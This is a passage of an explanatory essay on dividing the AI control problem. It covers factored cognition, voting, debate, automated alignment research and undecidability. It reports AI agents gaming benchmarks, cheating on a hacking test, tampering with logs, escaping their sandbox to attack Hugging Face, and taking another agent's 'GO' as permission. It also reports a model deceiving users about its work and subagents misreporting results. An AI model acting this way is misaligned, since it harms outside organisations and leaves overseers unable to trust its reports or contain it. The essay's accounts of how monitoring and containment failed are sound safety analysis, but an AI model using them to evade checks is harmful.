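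In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth relayed one participant's account of the trial. Players spent most of their time catching up with the notes and often repeated one another's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Another player remembered a puzzle about primes that went better. The group could see that it needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and one person could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

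The cube puzzle suggests why such cases were rare. A program can solve it by listing the cubes in order, sorting the digits of each, and looking for a sorted string that occurs exactly five times. Writing this program takes a few minutes. The hard part is thinking to sort the digits, and nobody can do part of that step and leave the rest to someone else.

The trial is weak evidence about factored cognition in general. A relay is a chain in which nobody can ask an earlier player what a note means, and the players had little time to develop good habits for working this way. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person on the cube puzzle, or over 1,500 ten-minute turns, because explaining half-finished work is so hard. He later said that he would have been much more hopeful with half-hour turns. Ought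 chose demanding conditions because a success under them would have supported an argument for safety, but a failure under them does not show that easier versions would also fail.

### Wentworth's argument and the replies

Wentworth thinks the trial only confirmed what anyone who has worked in a company already knows. He accepts that people can divide some problems, as production lines show. But if factored cognition is the main strategy for alignment, people have to divide every sub-problem, and then divide the resulting sub-problems too. The strategy fails if there is even one that nobody can divide without missing something crucial.

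If alignment involves 100 sub-problems and people have an independent 99 percent chance of being able to divide each one, the chance that they can divide all of them is 37 percent. With 500 sub-problems, it is less than 1 percent. However, Wentworth's argument applies only to methods that require every piece of work to be small. A company can give an indivisible problem to one expert for a year. People can also go back and divide the larger problem differently. The argument is therefore a strong objection to relying on division everywhere, but a much weaker one to using it where it works.

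He also worries that persuasive errors will get further up the tree than dull ones, even if everyone is honest, because people pass on what convinces them. Someone near the bottom might ignore their question and argue convincingly that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Suppose 1 percent of the answers at the bottom are wrong but irresistible, and each person passes up the most convincing of ten answers. The chance that a person passes up such an error is about 10 percent at the first level and 63 percent at the second, and by the third it is nearly certain. This calculation assumes that nobody can recognize an irresistible error by checking it, and the relay trial didn't test that assumption.

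Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that human organizations are a poor guide to HCH. Economists attribute the waste in firms and markets mainly to conflicting interests, and most of it disappears from their models if everyone wants the same thing. In HCH all the participants are copies of one person, so nobody has a reason to take credit for someone else's work or hide a mistake. Labour is also free. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons but thought Wentworth had not explained why these two advantages would not be enough.

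Wentworth answered that he had worked in startups of about 20 people who mostly did share a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought the harder problem was information, such as working out whose contribution led to a result. Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating what each could do. They ended most of the negotiating by charging one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The price was useful because each resident could see from it how much risk an outing posed to the others.

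An engineer described a similar problem in design work. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. The engineer thought the project would collapse if 100 people each had a tenth of the time.

Dai's point weakens the comparison with bureaucracies, but it doesn't explain the relay results. The players had little reason to compete, and their difficulty was understanding one another's notes. Shah addressed this difficulty better by arguing that developers could work out a detailed way of cooperating once and give it to every copy of an AI model, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depends on such a protocol, it should be central to the proposals and people should be testing it now.

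### Summaries of summaries

Experiments have gone better when researchers divided the task themselves. In 2021 a team at OpenAI led by Jeff Wu trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books. It summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. The people training it could judge each step without reading the book. People who had read the books rated about 5 percent of the summaries as highly as the average human-written one. Dividing the task reduced the work of supervision, but the model summarized early chapters without access to later ones, so it could omit a detail that mattered 20 chapters later.

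Mistakes also accumulate when a calculation has more levels. In *Factored Cognition*, a post that shares its title with the LessWrong sequence, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. At the shallowest level of nesting, the model was right 66 percent of the time when it worked step by step and 15 percent when it answered directly. With two more levels, these figures fell to 17 and 2 percent. Working step by step helped at every level.

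### A million moves without a mistake

Long calculations can become very reliable if people can check each step separately. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading language models that had to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but failed almost completely with more.

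Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, prompts a language model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next move. The model returns a move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats each prompt until the model has given one answer k more times than any other, and it discards answers that are unusually long or badly formatted, because these are often wrong.

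If the model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, an answer that wins by k votes is right with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). Without voting, a model that errs once in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes in the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the expected number to about one, and a lead of three leaves only about a one in 1,000 chance of any mistake. Each extra vote divides the expected number of mistakes by about 1,000, so the lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A task of a billion moves would need a lead of four to keep the chance of a mistake at about one in 1,000.

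Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, with a lead of three. The system made every move correctly.

The steps have to be small because answers count as votes for the same option only if they match. A model that is right on 99 percent of moves would write 100 consecutive moves correctly about 37 percent of the time. It would write 1,000 correctly only about four times in 100,000 attempts, so the correct answer would almost never receive a second vote. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the cost of reaching a given reliability therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves in each request.

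Voting also requires the errors to be reasonably independent, and those in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs were not. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs of the model never erred on the same move. During the full puzzle, though, a few positions were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

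Voting makes a wrong answer more likely when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. If voting stops once an answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time. If the required lead is ten votes, it wins only 2 percent of the time. So voting can remove occasional slips but not a misconception that every copy of the model shares.

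Every request contained a correct strategy, so the system didn't have to work out how to divide the puzzle, which a short ordinary program could have solved. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, and left finding plans for later. In preliminary experiments, they let models propose and vote on ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers, and they call the results promising. They say that how widely the method applies depends on whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way, or whose division would take too much computing to find.

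They also expect safety benefits, because a model that sees only one small step has little influence and few opportunities to collude with other models. That is plausible for the models carrying out the steps. But whoever divides an open-ended problem has to understand the whole of it, and a harmful plan can consist entirely of steps that look harmless. If an AI divides the problem, people still have to control that AI.

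### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, proposed an experiment called sandwiching that more closely resembles people overseeing a more capable agent. A non-expert works with a model that knows more about some subject, and researchers compare the pair's answers with an expert's, which are kept hidden from the pair. Wentworth expected such pairs to do badly. He argued that a lawyer and a business owner who knows no law usually draft a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law. A commenter replied that sandwiching can measure any method of oversight, including methods that don't divide the problem.

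Debate has had some success in such tests. In 2024 a team led by Akbir Khan had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had no help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. However, the debaters could show the judges verified quotations from the story, which the judges could understand, whereas people overseeing a superintelligent agent might not understand the evidence.

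The same year, a team at Google DeepMind led by Zachary Kenton tried debate on a wider range of tasks, with weak models as judges. Debate was more reliable than letting a single AI argue for a randomly assigned answer. It also helped judges who lacked a text that the debaters could read. But when the judge and the debaters had the same information and differed only in ability, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

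In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT estimated how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had models play four games in which one side oversees the other, and measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results. They used the results to calculate the chance of success when trusted models oversee somewhat stronger ones, which in turn oversee still stronger ones. For a total gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91 percent, the estimated chance was 52 percent in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia (a party game about finding liars), 10 percent in finding a backdoor hidden in code, and 9 percent in a war game.

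The games are small and have clear winners, and the estimates depend on fitted curves, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real AI system. The decline as the gap grows is more informative. A safety case that relies on a chain of overseers would need evidence about the gap at each link, and someone would have to measure the abilities of a system that might benefit from hiding them.

### Ten failures, one at a time

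AI agents have also begun to work on separate alignment problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, power seeking, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, looked for a way to train it out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

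For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were partial. In the main sycophancy run, the best method closed about 26 percent of the gap between the original scores and perfect ones.

Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

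The benchmarks showed the agents when they were making progress, much like the clicks of Simon's defective safe. But an agent can raise its benchmark score without solving the problem. When agents saw only one benchmark for hidden instructions, they closed 71 percent of the gap on it but only 2 percent on a second benchmark, and the model became worse on a third. In the main experiment, using several benchmarks for each failure made this less likely. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

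It is unclear whether the ten fixes would work together. The agents developed them on five different small models, and each search scored only its own failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fix for one failure could therefore have caused another without affecting the score. In response, they ran new searches that scored ten kinds of behaviour at once, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. These searches did not combine the earlier fixes. They also scored a different list of behaviours, which added self-harm and child safety but left out power seeking, hidden instructions and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The results show that one search can improve many behaviours together, but not that separately developed fixes would still work in one model.

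The joint searches improved all ten behaviours on both models, and improving one behaviour rarely made another significantly worse. Safety and helpfulness conflicted more. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt did more than twice as well as the eventual winner, but the researchers' rules excluded it because the trained model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 attempts excluded on that model, 69 had this problem.

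Ten acceptable fixes could add up to an unacceptable model. Suppose ten teams each correct one failure, and each fix makes the model refuse 2 percent of harmless requests. If the fixes affect requests independently, the combined model refuses about 18 percent, even though each team could have passed its own test. To prevent this, the teams would need a shared limit on refusals, much as the teams building a spacecraft share a limit on its mass. They can set such a limit only for side effects they know about.

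Mitigating one failure can worsen another, so Chen and colleagues again used a joint search when they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 percent in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The audit had also guided the search, so the 65 percent probably overstates how well the model would do in a fresh test.

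### Two questions without a benchmark

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional money for computing. The original authors graded one of the agents' papers 2 and the other 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

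The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' early hypotheses were sensible and resembled the researchers' own first ideas.

But the agents abandoned those ideas after small, quick tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then, with more than 100 hours left, began arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

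Several parts of the research process worked reasonably well here, but the process as a whole failed. The agents could propose ideas, run experiments and obtain useful criticism, but they lacked the judgement to decide which criticism was fatal and when to give up on an approach. That judgement is hard to assign to a separate part because it depends on all the others. Dividing the work did help with checking facts. Subagents invented or misreported results on five occasions, and the agent in charge caught every case.

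The study is small, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's organizers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw much the same failures, though more capable models may do better. The AI reviewers in the agents' own checking process rejected every draft they reviewed, so it is unclear whether they would have recognized a good paper.

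Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so the underlying model does not explain the difference in results. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after each attempt, while the agents in the other study had to judge whether an experiment had brought them closer to an answer. The control problem includes both kinds of work. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves their agents without a score to improve. Dividing the problem into measurable failures could therefore speed up work on those failures but leave the unmeasured ones unsolved.

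Experts had spent months on the same questions, so they could see that the two papers were bad. People assessing a proposed method of controlling a superintelligent agent would have no finished answer to compare it with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, even if no agent sabotages the research, the results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next system.

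## What failures of AI systems in 2026 show about combining safeguards

AI developers already divide the control problem, mostly by type of safeguard. They train a model to behave well, run it in a restricted computing environment, monitor what it does, and limit the tools and data it can use. In 2026, agents at several companies got past some of these safeguards, and the incidents are early evidence about how well the safeguards work together.

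### What the layers assume about one another

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. Once employees and customers give the model wider access, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and the controls built into the product.

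OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

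The guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. They cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use. Several of them amount to claims about what one part needs from another:

- Alignment training has to make dangerous attempts rare, because the other layers will miss some of them.
- Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The automated graders that score the model must not see this reasoning, or training could reward the model for hiding its plans.
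- Investigators need records that an agent can't alter, so developers have to store transcripts out of its reach.
- Containment has to hold until someone stops the run, so monitoring has to raise the alarm and pause the run quickly.
- Tests of alignment have to reflect ordinary behaviour, so developers should track how often a model recognizes a test and set a limit.

Some of these safeguards depend on each other. Containment protects the records that monitoring needs, and monitoring limits how long containment has to hold. An agent that breaks one safeguard may therefore weaken another, so their failures are not independent.

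OpenAI also wants staff to argue against a run before it starts and to list the risks that remain. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks following all the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries partly about the reliance on lists, which can't cover a danger nobody has thought of.

### The Hugging Face incident

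In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on these models escaped their test environment and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

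The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs along the way.

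Some parts failed. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which each agent worked, but the agents found unknown weaknesses in it. Alignment training had also failed. During one of the training runs behind the main model, complex forms of cheating became more common, and training reinforced them.

Other layers were missing because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without many of the protections in customers' versions. It also did not run the monitors that read chains of thought on these tests. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software of its ordinary product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The test setup was therefore a common-cause failure, in which one decision removed several safeguards at once.

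Even rare exceptions of this kind can account for most of the total risk. Suppose alignment training, containment and monitoring each fail in one run in a hundred, independently of one another. All three fail together in one run in a million. If one run in a thousand has containment alone, the overall rate rises to about 11 in a million, ten of them from the exceptions. OpenAI's exceptions were also hacking tests, in which containment was especially likely to fail.

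The assumption that the agents were independent was also false. Suppose an escape requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents escapes is about 0.1 percent. If the agents can share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery, so an escape is almost certain, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal this.

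OpenAI believes that the unauthorized communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together. The training succeeded, but it undermined another part of the system that relied on agents staying separate. This is an interface failure much like the one on the Mars Polar Lander, where the legs unfolded as intended but the software misread the movement.

Permission was another weak interface. One agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. Asking for permission gives little protection if the agent accepts it from anyone. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack went ahead without them. An attack needs only some of the agents, so good behaviour by most of them would not have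 been enough to prevent it.

The people involved had a similar problem. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the board. Staff repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

The agents' break-in at OpenAI also threatened its monitoring. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring alert still exposed the agents on 19 July, but Hugging Face had publicly disclosed its breach three days earlier. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they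 had already been revoked, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

### Tests that reached real organizations

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

In Anthropic's case, the clearest failure was at the interface between the test's design and its network setup. The designers of a hacking test may assume that its network is closed, while the people who set up the network leave an outside connection open. A model can then attack a real company while doing exactly what the test asks. Better alignment training would prevent this only if the model learned to check whether its target was real. Testing the model and the network separately might not reveal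 the problem, since the danger arises when someone connects them.

### A safeguard that weakens as the agent improves

Monitoring a model depends on how much its reasoning and actions reveal, a property OpenAI calls monitorability. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that has the same intention but doesn't write it down. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning had become harder to monitor in that model.

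Greater ability in a model can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose a new model is ten times as likely as its predecessor to escape its sandbox, and ten times as likely to go unnoticed if it does. It is then a hundred times as likely to escape unnoticed. A failure rate measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about the next model's, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

Better models can also make better monitors. OpenAI's system uses AI models to review reasoning and actions, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This may help monitoring keep up with the agents being monitored. But a monitor trained similarly to the agent it watches may share its blind spots. In July, some agents also followed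 instructions from other agents too readily.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the criteria for the first would focus on monitorability. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, developers would still need monitoring after solving alignment. They would also need a good measure of ability to know when they had reached a limit. OpenAI favours one based partly on how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that this measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

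### Finding failures and fixing them

The incidents also give some reason for optimism. Developers found the failures, stopped them and traced many of them to causes they could fix, which is how aviation became safer. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch new kinds of failure.

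A second incident, about two months after the first, was a fairer test of combined safeguards. On 20 September a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Containment had failed again, but this time monitoring caught the failure.

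In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that all requests to the models are refused if Control Room becomes unavailable. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research programs are scattered and change often. This is a good use of decomposition, since engineers can test one small mechanism instead of every experiment. But it doesn't shorten the time needed to notice a problem. At September's speeds, detection and the start of human review would take up to 18 minutes, about 30 times as long as the stop.

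Testing also caught a problem before release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, deceiving users more often about what it had done and pushing ahead without permission. OpenAI had already listed staying within permitted limits among the behaviours it was working on after July, but its training had not reliably produced the behaviour it wanted.

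Mowshowitz had warned about this before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that existing tests had missed in a long-running model, and the monitoring and training OpenAI added before restoring access. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing the model but argued that repeated fixes help only if they address the underlying problem. If models keep working around restrictions to finish their tasks, he doesn't think catching each attempt is a lasting solution.

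His objection is strongest for alignment training, where similar behaviour has returned in different models, and weaker for monitoring, which caught the September escape quickly. But two incidents are too few to estimate how often monitoring will work, and a developer learns only about the escapes that somebody notices.

### What outsiders could check

The agents in these incidents were far from superintelligent. In July they got in one another's way, left plans that people could read, and spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scoring program didn't make. A safeguard that fails against such agents is unlikely to hold against a much more capable one with the same aims. A safeguard's success against them is weaker evidence of how it would perform against a more capable agent, which might hide its plans and avoid wasted effort.

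Most of the detail about July comes from OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent three investigators, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the start at 26 June. Neither period includes the early warnings in May or the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

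A commenter on the investigators' report called for the kind of access and editorial independence that crash investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for independent investigations that would also judge whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes. The number of incidents is disputed. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that involved a loss of control.

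In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations deeper access to its models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them doing so, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

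## Theorems on what no checker can decide

Mathematicians have proved that no checker can examine a program before it runs and always decide correctly whether it would cause harm. Such a checker would let developers build agents however they liked and discard the dangerous ones before running them. Monitoring and testing, by contrast, reveal a failure only when an agent misbehaves where people are looking. People disagree about whether controlling an agent requires a checker that is right about every program.

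### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, while others run forever, for example because they enter a loop with no exit. The halting problem is to decide which will happen, given a program's text and its input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose someone has written a program H that always gives the right answer. Someone else can then use H to write a program C, which takes the text of any program p and does two things:

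1. It uses H to find out whether p halts when p receives its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, C runs forever. If the answer is no, C stops.

When C runs on its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can always predict correctly whether a given program will halt on a given input. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

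Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no checker can always decide whether a program adds two numbers correctly. Given any program p and input x, someone can write a new program that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then adds its two numbers. The new program adds correctly if p halts on x, and otherwise never answers. A checker that could always tell whether a program adds correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other behaviour.

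The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long or contains a certain command. It also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer with no outside input, a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so people could in principle run it until it stopped or repeated a state. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, so this doesn't help in practice.

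### Deciding whether a program will harm people

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2016) applies these ideas to the control problem. It assumes the best case, in which people can state exactly what counts as harm.

In one model of containment, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D that describes the state of the world. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever running R on D would harm people and lets it run otherwise. The strategy therefore needs a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people.

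Alfonseca and colleagues show that no such function exists by describing a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and input I, runs T on I without affecting the outside world, and then executes a command that harms people. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem. They connect this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, and that its programming language includes a harmful command.

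Engineers can verify some programs, such as those that schedule trains. Some researchers argue that verification works only for very restricted programs, whereas people would want a superintelligence to work on problems like epidemics and poverty, with the whole world as its input.

"Busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping, illustrate how hard it can be to prove whether a program stops. A program with five internal states fits in a table with ten entries. Two researchers found the best one known in 1989, but in 2016 there were still about 40 others that nobody could prove would run forever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof in 2024, 35 years after the 1989 discovery. The general problem is undecidable, but people could solve this instance with methods suited to the remaining programs.

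### Choosing a program that people can check

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks of the paper's publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, if a program only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, anyone can see what it will do.

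CSER also denies that results about arbitrary programs carry over to superintelligence. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program by hand, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to calculate for reasons. Developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs as parts of itself. CSER concedes that such a system's behaviour might still be very hard to predict in practice.

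Under the definition of containment, the control strategy must also allow every harmless program to run, as well as prevent harm. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a strategy that sometimes stops harmless programs. For example, a checker could reject every program that it can't prove safe within an hour. It would reject HaltHarm whenever it couldn't work out whether T halts, and nobody would be harmed.

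Builders can also check a property of the program's text that guarantees the behaviour they want. In the earlier example of a hospital pump, suppose only one line of the program can drive the motor, and the program can reach that line only by passing a check on the hourly total. An engineer can confirm this without knowing whether the rest of the program ever halts. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (De Melo and three colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for whole AI systems, which would be built from operations already proved to be aligned, in designs that always halt. This works only if the method of combining the operations preserves their alignment.

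### When nobody wrote the program

Choosing a checkable program is harder when training produces the program. Nobody decides how a trained neural network reaches its answers, so it may have no line like the pump's for an engineer to inspect.

The main obstacle here is the amount of computation needed, not undecidability. A typical language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, or piece of text, so it always finishes a reply of limited length. A checker could therefore decide whether any prompt of 1,000 tokens produces a harmful reply by trying them all, if people can say which replies are harmful. But if there are 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^4699 such prompts. A shortcut would require understanding the network. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved that even for a simple kind of network, deciding whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output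 is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

Developers could train only networks they know how to check, but they might have to give up much of the capability that makes training attractive. CSER suggests avoiding arbitrary programs, but this would make coding agents less useful, because their value comes from writing and running new programs. Developers can limit what those programs can access, but they then depend on the kind of containment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

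Developers could instead put a small, verified program between the network and the world, like the pump's limit on doses. But as with a verified kernel, this would not stop the agent from misleading people. So the reply to Alfonseca and colleagues succeeds against their theorem, but it doesn't give developers a way to check a capable trained agent.

### Impossibility results by kind

Other impossibility results concern learning, voting and control. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 and sort them by what makes the task impossible:

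- Limits of deduction prevent certainty about every program or mathematical statement. They include Turing's and Rice's theorems and the argument about containment. They assume that one method must handle an unlimited range of cases.
- Indistinguishability arises when different causes produce the same observations. For example, someone who loses at chess may be playing badly or may want to lose. Observers can't tell what people want from behaviour alone, without assumptions about how people plan.
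- Limits of induction arise because many patterns fit the same finite experience. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This assumes that all problems are equally likely, whereas real problems have structure that a method can exploit.
- Trade-offs arise when people want several things that can't all be had together. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. People can still choose which condition to give up.
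- Intractability means that a problem has a solution in principle, but finding it would take too much time, memory or human understanding.

Brcic and Yampolskiy mark about 30 of the results as proven, most of them from mathematics and other established fields. Several results specific to advanced AI are weaker. The two consider it an open question whether people can always switch off an intelligent agent. They also note that Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable covers only literal obedience under "degenerate conditions", and would equally show that people can't control themselves. Such proofs rely on orders like "disobey this order", which nobody can carry out.

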